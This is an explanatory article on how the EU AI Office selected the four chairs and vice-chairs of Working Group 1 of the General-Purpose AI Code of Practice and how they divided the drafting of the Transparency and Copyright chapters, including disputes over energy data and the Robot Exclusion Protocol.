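# The chairs and vice-chairs of Working Group 1 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: how they were selected and how they divided the work

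## The role and its conditions: the AI Office's call of July 2024

Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert co-chaired Working Group 1, which drafted the transparency and copyright rules of the European Union's first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). Rishi Bommasani and Céline Castets-Renard were the vice-chairs. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that organised the drafting, chose all four from outside experts who had volunteered for unpaid work. The European Commission (2024) announced the appointments on 30 September 2024.

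The Code belongs to the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. One chapter of the Act deals with general-purpose AI models: models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different systems. Large language models are the familiar case. A company or other body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market is a "provider". The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, contains four duties for providers:

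- (a) Keep technical documentation of the model up to date, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Annex XI of the Act is the list of minimum contents.
- (b) Give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems ("downstream providers"), so that they understand what the model can and cannot do and can meet their own obligations. Annex XII is the minimum list here.
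- (c) Put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect reservations of rights. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, rightsholders can reserve their works against text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis on which model training depends.
- (d) Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

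Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from (a) and (b), but not from (c) and (d). They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable or most widely used models. So the documentation and copyright rules, which the AI Office would assign to a single working group, apply to different sets of companies.

These duties are short, and a provider can't tell exactly what phrases such as "sufficiently detailed" require. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice that fill in the detail. Signing a code is voluntary. A provider may rely on one to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a technical standard from the European standards bodies) is available. Providers that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

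The voluntary code had to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*. If no code was final by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write its own common rules. At the time of the call, the Commission could also approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the Union, so anyone who volunteered as a chair in 2024 was offering to write a text that might gain that status. The EU's legislators removed this power two years later, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

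### The planned process

The Act contains very little on how to write such a code, so the AI Office designed the procedure itself. It published the design on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, in its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024). The call invited organisations and experts to express interest in commenting on the drafts, and it also advertised the chair positions. Both groups had until 25 August to reply.

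At the same time, the AI Office opened a public consultation, intending to base the first draft on the answers. The background paper, the European AI Office's *Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), divides the questionnaire into three sections: transparency and copyright, systemic risk, and the later review and monitoring of the Code. The transparency and copyright section had four parts, one for each duty in Article 53(1). The AI Office first set a deadline of 10 September, then extended it to 18 September, the date on the copy of the questionnaire in *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), the response from COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain. The AI Office received more than 430 responses, according to its web page on the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

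After the consultation, the work was to move to a Plenary, an online assembly of all qualified applicants, who numbered nearly 1,000. To qualify, providers and other companies had to show existing or planned operations in the EU. Civil society and rightsholders' organisations had to be present in the EU and represent a wider group. Academics and other independent experts needed only relevant expertise and took part in a personal capacity.

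The European AI Office divided the Plenary into four working groups, and participants could join as many as they liked. Three dealt with how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how providers should manage it internally. Working Group 1 handled everything that applied to ordinary general-purpose models.

The AI Office planned to open the Plenary with a kick-off meeting in September 2024. The chairs would write a first draft from the consultation responses and share it with their groups. Three drafting rounds would follow, each with a working group meeting, and participants could comment at the meeting or in writing within two weeks. In each round the providers would also have a separate workshop with the chairs, because they were the Code's main addressees. The AI Office promised to make these discussions transparent to the rest of the Plenary, for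 instance by circulating minutes. The final text would be presented at a closing Plenary in April 2025, where the providers could say whether they expected to use it.

Working Group 1's remit had three items in the call: documentation for downstream providers and for the AI Office on the basis of Annexes XI and XII, policies to comply with EU copyright law, and "making publicly available a summary about the training content". Together these cover all four duties of Article 53(1). The summary had an awkward status from the start, though. The AI Office reserved the template and its accompanying guidance for itself, as a "minimum baseline", and left the working group only the possibility of adding further detail. (The summary later dropped out of the Code altogether.)

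### What the chairs were to do

The AI Act does not create the post of chair. Article 56(3) allows the AI Office to invite providers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code. It lists independent experts with civil society, industry, academia and downstream providers as stakeholders who "may support the process", though the experts appointed as chairs and vice-chairs would draft the code.

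The AI Office had a precedent for going further. Shortly before the appointments, Zenner and Kutterer wrote in Euronews (2024) that it had used the experience of the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation as a blueprint. By their account, many auditors thought the 2018 version of that code let companies do too little, too late. The Commission's disinformation team then pressed the companies to improve it, brought in civil society and pushed the participants to appoint an independent academic as chair. In 2024, however, the AI Office made the appointments itself instead of leaving them to the participants.

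The European AI Office's call described the chairs' part in the drafting in two different ways. In its description of the process, the chairs themselves "iteratively draft the first Code of Practice". A few pages later, the section on the role reads more like a description of a facilitator's job. It gives their main task as synthesising submissions, moderating discussions in the working group and helping to "facilitate the delivery of quality and efficient drafting". They were also responsible for agendas, scheduling, separate workshops, monitoring of progress and regular reports. In its short web notice, the European AI Office (2024) mentioned only the synthesising of submissions, which left out most of the work.

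The chairs also had to produce a final Code that reflected the submissions "as far as possible while ensuring a convincing implementation of the legal framework", two aims that could conflict. Plenary participants were to look for common ground, but the call contained no voting rule and did not require them to agree to the text. If rightsholders and providers, for example, wanted opposite things, the chairs would decide what to put in the draft, in consultation with the AI Office, which oversaw the whole process.

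The AI Office offered no pay and told candidates to expect weekly commitments and "intensive working periods" between September 2024 and April 2025, with regular meetings among the chairs and vice-chairs. A contractor would help with logistics and administration, such as consolidating the comments. A researcher's request for documents, posted on AsktheEU, a public website for such requests, names Intellera Consulting and Wavestone in that role. The call also provided for one chair to coordinate all four groups, but the AI Office never filled that post.

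The European AI Office opened the role to "academics or other independent experts", but the lack of pay favoured people with a salary from elsewhere. A professor or a researcher at an institute could do eight months of intensive part-time work without a fee if their employer allowed it. This would be much harder for a lawyer or consultant who relies on billable hours.

### The three criteria

The first criterion was expertise. Because the chairs would have to understand "highly technical submissions", candidates had to demonstrate knowledge of the topics of any of the four working groups. Accepted evidence included professional experience, publications, academic qualifications or faculty appointments, research projects, participation in research programmes, awards, "or similar". On paper this was a low bar, since academics who only wanted to comment in the Plenary had to offer almost the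 same evidence; the list for chairs added only professional experience. Because knowledge of any one group's topics was enough, a cybersecurity specialist would have met this criterion for a seat in the copyright group, and nobody had to master both halves of Working Group 1's subject.

Ability to do the job was a separate and more demanding test. The AI Office asked for people who could handle a complex process and many kinds of stakeholder. Candidates could show this through experience of similar work, such as synthesising comments from varied stakeholders, moderating large-scale discussions, monitoring progress or reporting regularly. They also had to be available for the whole period. Experience of drafting legal or regulatory text is not among the examples, which is odd because the chairs were to produce a document for companies to rely on before a regulator. An applicant could presumably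 have offered it under "or similar".

The European AI Office required that candidates "must have no financial interest or other interest" that might compromise their independence or keep them from being impartial and objective. Candidates also had to promise to work independently and serve the public interest. With their applications, they had to submit a curriculum vitae and declare any direct or indirect interests related to the drafting of the Code. The AI Office stated that the declarations and CVs of those it appointed "might be made publicly available".

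Read strictly, this condition would exclude a large share of the people who met the other two. Machine learning researchers may hold grants from AI companies or have worked for them, and copyright scholars may have advised publishers or platforms. The test was not limited to ties with providers, so for Working Group 1 a link to a music label or a news publisher could also count. A looser reading seems likelier, in which candidates declare their interests and the AI Office decides whether any are serious enough to matter. A rule that barred every interest would leave successful candidates with nothing to declare. But under the looser reading, the decision would depend entirely on the AI Office's judgement, and the call does not explain how the AI Office would exercise it.

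### What the call left open

The call's largest gap is that it does not define a disqualifying interest. It gives no examples, sets no threshold for shareholdings or research funding, and has no cut-off date after which a past job or consultancy stops counting. Candidates were to declare their interests with their application, but the call does not require them to update the declaration if new interests arise after appointment, and it has no procedure for removing a chair.

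The call left the method of selection just as open. It said little more than that the AI Office would "select between all interested individuals". It gave no scoring scheme or weights for the three criteria and named no selection panel, inside or outside the Commission. The AI Office may have explained more later, though too late to help those applying in August 2024. The AsktheEU request, from December 2025, seeks a slide presentation on the applications and the selection process that, according to the researcher, the AI Office shared with the Plenary at the start of the drafting.

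The AI Office also did not fix how many people would lead each group. It promised chairs and, "as appropriate", vice-chairs. The title of co-chair, which Oliver and Peukert would hold, does not appear in the call.

The openness on residence was partly deliberate. The European AI Office stated that academics and independent experts in the Plenary did not have to be present in the European Union, and its criteria for chairs contained no residence rule. Since the chairs were to come from the same pool of academics and experts, and the meetings were online partly to let people outside the EU attend, a candidate at an American or Canadian university had no reason to think the post was closed.

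The published criteria also did not include gender or geographic balance, but *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) lists both as considerations in the choice of the chairs, along with expertise, experience and independence.

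## The appointments of September 2024

Applications closed at 18:00 on Sunday 25 August 2024, and the Commission named the chairs on Monday 30 September. The AI Office had five weeks to read the applications, examine the declarations of interests and decide who would lead which group, but very little about that period is public.

There is apparently no public figure for the number of applicants, so outsiders can't tell how competitive the selection of the 13 successful candidates was. On its web page about the process, the European AI Office writes only that it picked the chairs "from interested independent experts". The slides on the selection that it showed the Plenary may contain a number. The number can't be estimated from the size of the Plenary, since most of its members presumably never volunteered as chairs.

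### Advice and questions before the launch

While the AI Office was deciding, Kai Zenner and Cornelia Kutterer described the kind of chairs it should look for in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, the Euronews article that traced the process back to the disinformation code. Zenner ran the office of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP), and had worked on the AI Act negotiations. Kutterer was managing director of the firm Considerati and an adviser to SaferAI, an AI safety organisation. They expected the appointments in mid-September and assumed the chairs would be the "de facto pen holders". This turned out to describe the job better than the part of the call that presented the chairs as facilitators.

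Their main recommendation was to select by merit. They wanted people with strong technical, socio-technical or governance expertise on general-purpose models who also had experience of running committees at European or international level. The call was less strict on the second point and accepted any experience of similar work. They did not list legal expertise, although they counted intellectual property among the sensitive subjects ahead, so their criteria, taken literally, fit the transparency half of Working Group 1 much better than the copyright half.

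They argued firmly that independent chairs would be crucial to the credibility and balance of the process. They thought providers would dominate the drafting in any case because of the additional workshops. They seem to have expected a chair and a vice-chair for each group, plus the coordinator, for a total of nine appointments.

Mid-September passed without an announcement. In the last full week before the launch, three MEPs sent the Commission a written question about the appointments: Voss, from the centre-right European People's Party; Svenja Hahn, a German member of the liberal Renew group; and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green. Kroet reports in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* that they asked how the Commission was selecting the chairs and how they could deliver an adequate Code in so little time. Zenner worked for Voss, so his article and the question were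 not entirely separate. But the other two signatories came from rival groups, so the question is hard to dismiss as one party's complaint.

Earlier in the year, in *Selection procedure for and profile of the director* (Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss, 2024), the same three had pressed the Commission on how it would choose the head of the AI Office. They wanted an international expert with a proven track record.

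On 24 September, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in the MLex news article *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the appointments. Thierry Breton, the commissioner who, according to Zenner and Kutterer, had suggested using codes for these models, had resigned eight days earlier. Such a disruption would explain why the names came later than Zenner and Kutterer expected. But Bertuzzi's wording was cautious, and the delay could have had a more ordinary cause, such as a large number of applications.

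The Commission had not answered the MEPs' question by the time it announced the names. Parltrack, a website that tracks the Parliament's documents, lists a question on the appointment of the chairs and vice-chairs dated 5 December 2024 in both *Written questions of Axel VOSS* and *Written questions of Svenja HAHN*. The identical title and date suggest one joint question. It may well be the September question with a much later date, but it could also be a second attempt. The lists include only questions, so they do not show whether the Commission ever replied. An answer in December would have come too late to affect the choice, because the chairs had already published a first draft and were about to publish another.

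### The announcement and its criteria

The Commission released the names on the day of the first Plenary, so participants could not comment on the choice before the process started. Its press release, *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), covers the selection in one sentence, which states that the AI Office had selected the independent experts after the call. A separate announcement, which includes a short biography of each chair, gives slightly more detail.

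That announcement had the chairs' work running from October to April instead of starting in September, so the late appointments had used up one of the eight months. This gives some weight to the MEPs' worry about the timetable. The Code came out about ten weeks late, but Goethe University Frankfurt's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt* attributes the delay mainly to the amount of coordination between the drafters and the Commission's departments.

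The criteria had also changed. The European Commission wrote that the selection had "prioritised expertise, independence, and ensuring geographical diversity and gender balance". Geographical diversity and gender balance were new, and the Commission did not mention the call's criterion of ability to do the job, arguably the most relevant one for a process with several hundred participants.

In their opening statement to the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs restore something like it by adding "experience" to the list. In the Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they also specified that independence included an "absence of financial interests", as the call had required.

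Applicants could not have known from the call that the AI Office would consider country and gender diversity, but few people familiar with Brussels would have been surprised. Zenner and Kutterer had predicted it, calling both "typical considerations" for the EU. The announcement does not make clear how much weight they carried. The AI Office might have used them to break ties between equally good candidates, or it might have started from a target and filled it.

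The chairs and vice-chairs were five women and eight men. Working Group 1 had two women and two men, and was the only group with an even split. Working Group 3, on technical risk mitigation, had three men and no women, so the AI Office can't have required gender balance within every group.

### The four appointees

Working Group 1 also had the largest leadership team, with two co-chairs and two vice-chairs. The other groups each had one chair and two vice-chairs. It was the only group whose leaders had a subject in their titles, which was "Transparency" for Oliver and Bommasani and "Copyright" for Peukert and Castets-Renard. The AI Office had evidently decided before the first meeting that the group's remit was two jobs. This also made recruiting easier, since very few people are experts in both model documentation and copyright law.

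**Nuria Oliver** was the director of the ELLIS Alicante Foundation, a Spanish research foundation, and co-founder and vice-president of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. She has a doctorate in AI from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had worked for 25 years on human-centric AI, which roughly means AI designed around the people who use it or are affected by it. She had worked in universities, companies and non-governmental organisations. She was a fellow of the IEEE and the ACM, international societies for engineers and computer scientists.

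Two of her other posts were more closely related to the Code. She was an independent member of the board of Spain's AI supervisory agency, so she had some experience of the regulators' side. She also belonged to the expert advisory panel of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, whose lead writer, Daniel Privitera, became a vice-chair of Working Group 3. This overlap suggests that governments consulted a fairly small pool of people on these models. *Europe gathers global experts to draft ‘Code of Practice’ for AI* (2024), an ELLIS Alicante press clipping from the day after the announcement, wrongly lists her and Peukert among the "distinguished industry chairs", although the posts were not open to industry.

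**Alexander Peukert** was professor of civil, commercial and information law at Goethe University Frankfurt. He had worked on European and international copyright law for more than 25 years and had recently concentrated on its intersection with AI. He had been a member of the copyright committee of GRUR, the German association for the protection of intellectual property, since 2004. He was also a founding member of the European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, and had chaired it in 2023/2024. Of the four, he had the specialism closest to his task. His faculty's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* links his role to Article 53(1)(c), the duty to have a copyright policy.

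**Rishi Bommasani** was the society lead at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. (The Commission's announcement omits the word "Foundation".) "Foundation model" is an older, still common term for much the same thing as a general-purpose AI model. Bommasani studied the societal impact of these models and argued for a bigger role for academic research in policy. This work was directly relevant to the group, which had to decide what providers should disclose about their models. His official biography is the least informative of the four, since much of it lists the newspapers and journals that had covered his research.

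**Céline Castets-Renard** was a full professor in the civil law faculty of the University of Ottawa, where she held a research chair on accountable AI in a global context. Her expertise was broader than that of Peukert, who specialised in copyright. Besides copyright, she worked on AI law, privacy, the regulation of online platforms and the effects of technology on human rights, usually by comparing legal systems. Chaire IA's *Professor Céline Castets-Renard appointed vice-chair*, a notice from her research chair, describes her as responsible for drafting the copyright-related rules.

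The four look strong on expertise. Each pair knew its subject, and the two copyright drafters were the only law professors among the 13. But because both worked on copyright, the transparency pair had no lawyer, although it too was writing provisions that companies would rely on in front of a regulator. An article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2025) made a broader criticism in April, arguing that academics were leading the drafting and that many of them had no legal expertise or experience of technical standardisation. The point about legal expertise doesn't apply to the copyright pair but fits the transparency pair better, and none of the four official biographies includes any work on technical standards. The article also complained that the European Parliament had no input, which is hard to reconcile with the European AI Office's timeline, in which the Parliament invited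 the chairs and vice-chairs to a meeting on 11 December 2024.

The evidence on the call's second test, the ability to do the job, is more uneven. Oliver had helped to found an international research network and was running a foundation, and Peukert had chaired a learned society. These roles suggest some practice in getting independent-minded people to agree on a text or a plan. The vice-chairs' biographies mention research leadership but no example of moderating a large consultation, though the full CVs, which the AI Office had, may have included one. On independence, all four had their main posts at universities or a research foundation. None of the biographies lists a current job with a provider or a rightsholder, but critics later looked for less obvious ties.

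### Experts based outside the EU

Both co-chairs of Working Group 1 worked in the EU and both vice-chairs in North America. Across the 13, the picture depends heavily on what one counts. The Commission put a country after each name, apparently the person's nationality, and by that measure the chairs were overwhelmingly European. By place of work they were not. The following count uses the biographies in the announcement:

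| Working group | Chairs and vice-chairs | With an EU country after their name | At an institution in the EU | At an institution outside the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 10 | 4 | 8 |

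The remaining member of Working Group 2, Alexander Zacherl, was an independent systems designer. Three of the eight were at Stanford. Two more were at Oxford and Cambridge, although the Commission's list of countries doesn't include the United Kingdom. The list gives Castets-Renard's country as "France" and that of Marietje Schaake, who chaired Working Group 4 from a post at Stanford, as "Netherlands". "Geographical diversity" was therefore true of both the listed countries and the workplaces, but a reader who saw only the countries would have thought that most of the work was being done in the EU.

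Zenner and Kutterer had argued for recruiting abroad before the names were announced. They pointed out that many leading experts on AI safety worked outside the EU, and that a number of well-known ones had already volunteered. The Code would also matter globally, they argued, and the AI Act requires codes to take international approaches into account. They expected companies from outside the EU to be more willing to accept a text that internationally respected experts had helped to write. But they also asked for "strong EU representation", because they thought the Code should focus on EU values.

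The first of these arguments is weaker for Working Group 1 than for the other three groups. It concerns AI safety, and the specialists in systemic risk were scattered across North America and Britain. It also applies reasonably well to Bommasani, whose centre studied the models that the Code was about. It hardly applies to copyright, because the text had to implement EU copyright law and most experts on that law are in Europe. Castets-Renard's comparative work is a better argument for her appointment, because many of the companies that would apply the rules were used to American law.

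On the other hand, the chairs were writing a text by which a European regulator would judge companies, and for the sake of accountability one might reasonably want most of them to live under the rules they wrote. The Commission applied a similar principle to another body under the AI Act, the scientific panel that advises the AI Office and alerts it to emerging risks. Its announcement, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, asked for 60 members and required 80% of them to be from EU or EFTA states (EFTA is the free-trade association of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland).

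Under that rule, at least 11 of the 13 chairs would have had to be from those countries. Ten were, going by the countries in the announcement, but only four worked in one of them. The comparison is a little unfair, because the panel is a standing body and the chairs had a single text to write. Still, it's odd that the panel, which gives advice, has a stricter rule than the chairs, who did the drafting.

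Events could have tested only the tactical argument. Goethe University Frankfurt reports that 26 providers eventually signed the Code, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as Zenner and Kutterer had hoped. But signing brought legal advantages regardless of who wrote the text, so the signatures are weak evidence that appointing experts from abroad persuaded providers to sign.

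## How the four divided the drafting, October 2024 to July 2025

Working Group 1 operated as two groups from the start. In the September announcement, Oliver and Bommasani's titles covered transparency, and Peukert and Castets-Renard's covered copyright. Each pair kept its subject until the end. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a web edition of the Code with content from Alexander Zacherl, a vice-chair of Working Group 2, lists "Working Group 1: Transparency" and "Working Group 1: Copyright" separately.

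Of the four, only Peukert seems to have published a detailed account of the process. The others may not feel free to, because all the chairs had to sign a declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees in writing.

How each pair divided its work is apparently not public. Goethe University Frankfurt describes Peukert as responsible for "developing and refining drafts" on copyright, and Castets-Renard's research chair describes her role in nearly the same terms. Oliver and Bommasani refer to themselves as "we" in the introduction to their chapter.

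### The legal reason for two pairs

Peukert argues that the AI Office's four working groups had little basis in the AI Act. Working Group 1 combined the documentation and copyright duties, which the Act treats differently. The documentation duties help regulators and downstream providers understand a model, while the copyright duty protects people who may have no dealings with the provider. Only the documentation duties have an exemption for open-source models. The AI Office also split systemic risk, which the Act covers in a single article, among Working Groups 2, 3 and 4.

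In the final text, the Transparency chapter exempts open-source models unless they pose systemic risk, while the Copyright chapter covers them but relaxes one requirement. Other providers must prohibit copyright-infringing uses in their terms and conditions, but open-source providers only have to alert users to the prohibition in the model's documentation. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a free and open-source licence could not include such a contractual ban.

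This is a good reason to write two sets of rules but a weaker one to have two sets of authors, because one team could have written both and kept track of the exemption. Few people knew both subjects, which probably mattered at least as much.

In the end, the four duties in Article 53(1) went to three different drafters:

| Duty | Who wrote the detailed rules | Result | Exemption for open-source models without systemic risk |
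|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Documentation for authorities | Oliver and Bommasani | Transparency chapter | Yes |
| (b) Documentation for downstream providers | Oliver and Bommasani | Transparency chapter | Yes |
| (c) Copyright policy | Peukert and Castets-Renard | Copyright chapter | No |
| (d) Summary of training content | AI Office | Template outside the Code | No |

### From one document to three chapters

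The chairs published the first draft on 14 November 2024, about six weeks after the kick-off. It was a single 36-page document that opened with a statement from the whole group of 13, including Oliver and Peukert. Transparency and copyright shared a section on the rules for all general-purpose models, but each already had its own measures and recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain the purpose of the rules). Participants had until noon on 28 November to comment.

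The second draft came out on 19 December, three weeks after that deadline. It was still one document with all the names on it, but it had grown to 66 pages. The chairs had also reorganised the rules into broad "commitments", more specific "measures" for carrying them out, and "key performance indicators" for checking the results. In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that, at this pace, they had used their time "mainly to refine Commitments, Measures, and KPIs" and had not made sure that the parts fitted together or were easy to understand. They also warned readers not to treat an unchanged passage as settled, since they might not have reached it yet.

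They promised to make the parts fit together better, but the next draft separated them further. The European Commission published it on 11 March 2025 as four documents instead of one. All 13 chairs signed the common document, which contained a preamble, the objectives and a list of 18 commitments. Sixteen of these concerned systemic risk, and the remaining two covered all of Working Group 1's subject, one for each pair. The other three documents contained the detailed rules. Only Oliver and Bommasani signed the introduction to the Transparency section, and only Peukert and Castets-Renard signed the one to the Copyright section.

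By then the sections also differed in style and format. Peukert notes that the Transparency section included a form to fill in, while the Copyright section, which two law professors wrote, was in dense legal language. The section on systemic risk ran to 61 pages and included drawings and a glossary.

In the final version of 10 July 2025, three chapters replaced the common document. The European Commission's main web page on the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes them as "separately authored". Each chapter includes the same statement of objectives but numbers its commitments from 1, so the Code has three different commitments called "Commitment 1".

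The cover of the Transparency chapter lists Oliver as co-chair of Working Group 1 and Bommasani as vice-chair. The cover of the Copyright chapter lists Peukert and Castets-Renard in the same roles. In their introductory note to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, Oliver and Bommasani (2025) call themselves "Chair and Vice-Chair of the Transparency Chapter" and leave out the working group.

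The separation let xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sign only the Safety and Security chapter, an effect the AI Office may not have intended. xAI accepted the work of the nine chairs who dealt with systemic risk but not that of the four in Working Group 1. The European Commission allowed this, but xAI must show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties.

The Act expressly provides only for the opposite case, in which a provider of an ordinary model signs up to the Article 53 rules but not those on systemic risk. Peukert reasons that if the Commission accepts xAI's choice, it should also let a provider sign Transparency without Copyright, or the reverse. He concludes that in practice there are three codes. The legal position is less clear, since the Commission's signature form still refers to a single Code.

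### The documentation form and the missing energy data

Oliver and Bommasani's short chapter contains one commitment and three measures. Signatories draw up documentation for each model and keep it up to date. They give the relevant parts to downstream providers and, on request, to the AI Office. They maintain the quality, security and integrity of the information. National authorities must request the documentation through the AI Office and can obtain it only when strictly necessary for their supervision, for instance to assess a high-risk system that one company has built on another's model.

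Oliver and Bommasani's most distinctive choice was to write a "user-friendly" Model Documentation Form, which the Commission offers as an editable Word file. Without it, providers could have reported the information the Act requires in any format. A standard form saves work for small providers and makes it easier for the AI Office to compare models. The copyright pair produced no similar form. Signatories must describe their copyright policy in a single document that they write themselves.

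The completed form is not for the public. In the third draft, the pair reminded recipients that the Act requires them to keep the information confidential and protect trade secrets. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* credits the chapter with covering many aspects of a model but finds "missed opportunities" to use existing research on what makes transparency meaningful. The institute wanted rules to support trust in AI systems rather than create "a false sense of security".

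The most persistent dispute about the chapter concerns energy. Under the AI Act, a model's documentation must include its energy consumption. If a provider doesn't know the figure, it can base an estimate on the computing resources it used, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Energy and resource efficiency*. The Model Documentation Form has a place for this information, but the chapter contains an exemption for missing energy data.

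Oliver and Bommasani were working on a question that the legislators had not solved. Two weeks after the first draft, Euronews reported that Irina Orssich, the Commission's head of sector for AI policy, had said that AI's impact on energy use came up in the negotiations over the Act, but "it was hardly possible to measure it". She said the Commission was still looking for benchmarks. Some providers may also depend on a cloud company for the figures. These are plausible reasons for an exemption, but it isn't clear that they were Oliver and Bommasani's reasons.

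Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP who had followed the Act through Parliament, objected as soon as the final text was out. In late July he argued that the exemption violated the Act and urged the Commission to correct it when it assessed the Code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate in assessments published on 1 August. In October Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. He also argued that the exemption made the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

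The Commission had told him that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate and could not amend it to match the Act. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*). She asked the Commission to respond to the specific concerns about energy and to clarify why it thought it had no power to assess individual elements (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). She also asked how it would decide whether to give the Code general validity, but that question no longer applied after the legislators removed that power later in the year.

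Lagodinsky's reading of the Act looks fairly strong. The Act already lets providers who don't know their energy use estimate it from computing resources, so adding an exemption seems more lenient than the law. But the exemption may protect providers less than he feared. According to the Code's own objectives, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so a signatory that leaves out the energy figure could still be in breach.

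The Commission told Lagodinsky that it could assess the chapters only together, which is harder to defend because it lets companies sign them one at a time. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since assessing a code and signing one are separate legal steps, but a provider could reasonably find them confusing.

Anjinho closed the inquiry in October 2026. She encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's objectives on energy consumption data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), but an Ombudsman has no power to change the Code. The measurement problem was still unresolved in spring 2026. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) reports that the Commission was consulting AI developers until 15 May for a study on the Act's energy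 objectives and a possible energy label.

### The Robot Exclusion Protocol

Peukert and Castets-Renard also wrote a single commitment with five measures. It commits signatories to adopt a copyright policy, collect only lawfully accessible material when they crawl the web, respect rightsholders' reservations of rights, reduce the risk of infringing outputs, and set up a contact point for complaints. The measure on reservations caused one of the main disputes.

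A crawler can respect a rightsholder's reservation only if the reservation is machine-readable. The oldest common method of expressing one is the Robot Exclusion Protocol, in which a website's operator uses a text file called robots.txt to list the parts of the site that crawlers should not visit. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has published a specification for the protocol.

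According to COMMUNIA, the chair (who must be Peukert, since he led the copyright work) insisted throughout the drafting rounds that the Code could fully bind providers only to this protocol, because it was the only international standard available. For every other method of reserving rights, he thought the Code could require no more than "best efforts".

Rightsholders objected, and so did COMMUNIA, an unusual ally because it often wants copyright to be narrower. It argued that the Code should require full compliance with any standardised machine-readable method that might emerge later, and that neither the AI Act nor the copyright directive prevented this. It also considered the protocol a poor tool. A website's operator controls its robots.txt file, and much music and film reaches the public through other companies' platforms, so a songwriter, for example, can't change a streaming service's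 file.

Peukert's position had a practical advantage, since a company can check whether its crawler obeys a published specification, while "any appropriate method" might mean hundreds of incompatible ones. But COMMUNIA had the better case against limiting the commitment to the one standard that existed in 2025, because this advantage mainly justified limiting it to standards in general, not to that one in particular.

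The final text went some way towards the objectors. Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter*, kept the Robot Exclusion Protocol as a firm commitment and added a second one, to "identify and comply with other appropriate machine-readable protocols". These can include metadata attached to a work itself, which would help the songwriter. A protocol qualifies in either of two ways:

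- An international or European standards organisation has adopted it.
- It is state-of-the-art and technically implementable, rightsholders use it widely, and it has general agreement from an inclusive process of discussions at EU level.

COMMUNIA welcomed this as an answer to its calls, but the gain was mostly for the future. If Peukert was right that no other international standard existed, few if any other protocols could have qualified by the first route on the day of publication. The second route depended on discussions that the EU had not yet organised.

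Peukert and Castets-Renard also kept the Code separate from copyright law, stating in the recitals that following the Code does not amount to complying with EU copyright law. Rightsholders can still reserve their works in any way the directive allows, whether or not the Code covers it, so a provider could follow every measure and still lose a copyright case. This separation made a narrower commitment easier to accept, because rightsholders kept their claims in court, but it gave signatories less certainty than they may have hoped for.

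The same legal caution appears in the rules on outputs, which changed in every version. AI providers and civil society organisations heavily criticised the first draft's measures for downstream systems. COMMUNIA feared that these measures would effectively require filters on what users could generate. The second draft turned to models whose outputs were too similar to protected works, and the third to "memorisation", a model's tendency to store and repeat parts of its training data. COMMUNIA liked that change, but at the last Plenary session the chair said he was reconsidering it because memorisation is a technical term without a legal definition. The final chapter requires safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training content "in an infringing manner", so copyright law determines what counts as infringing.

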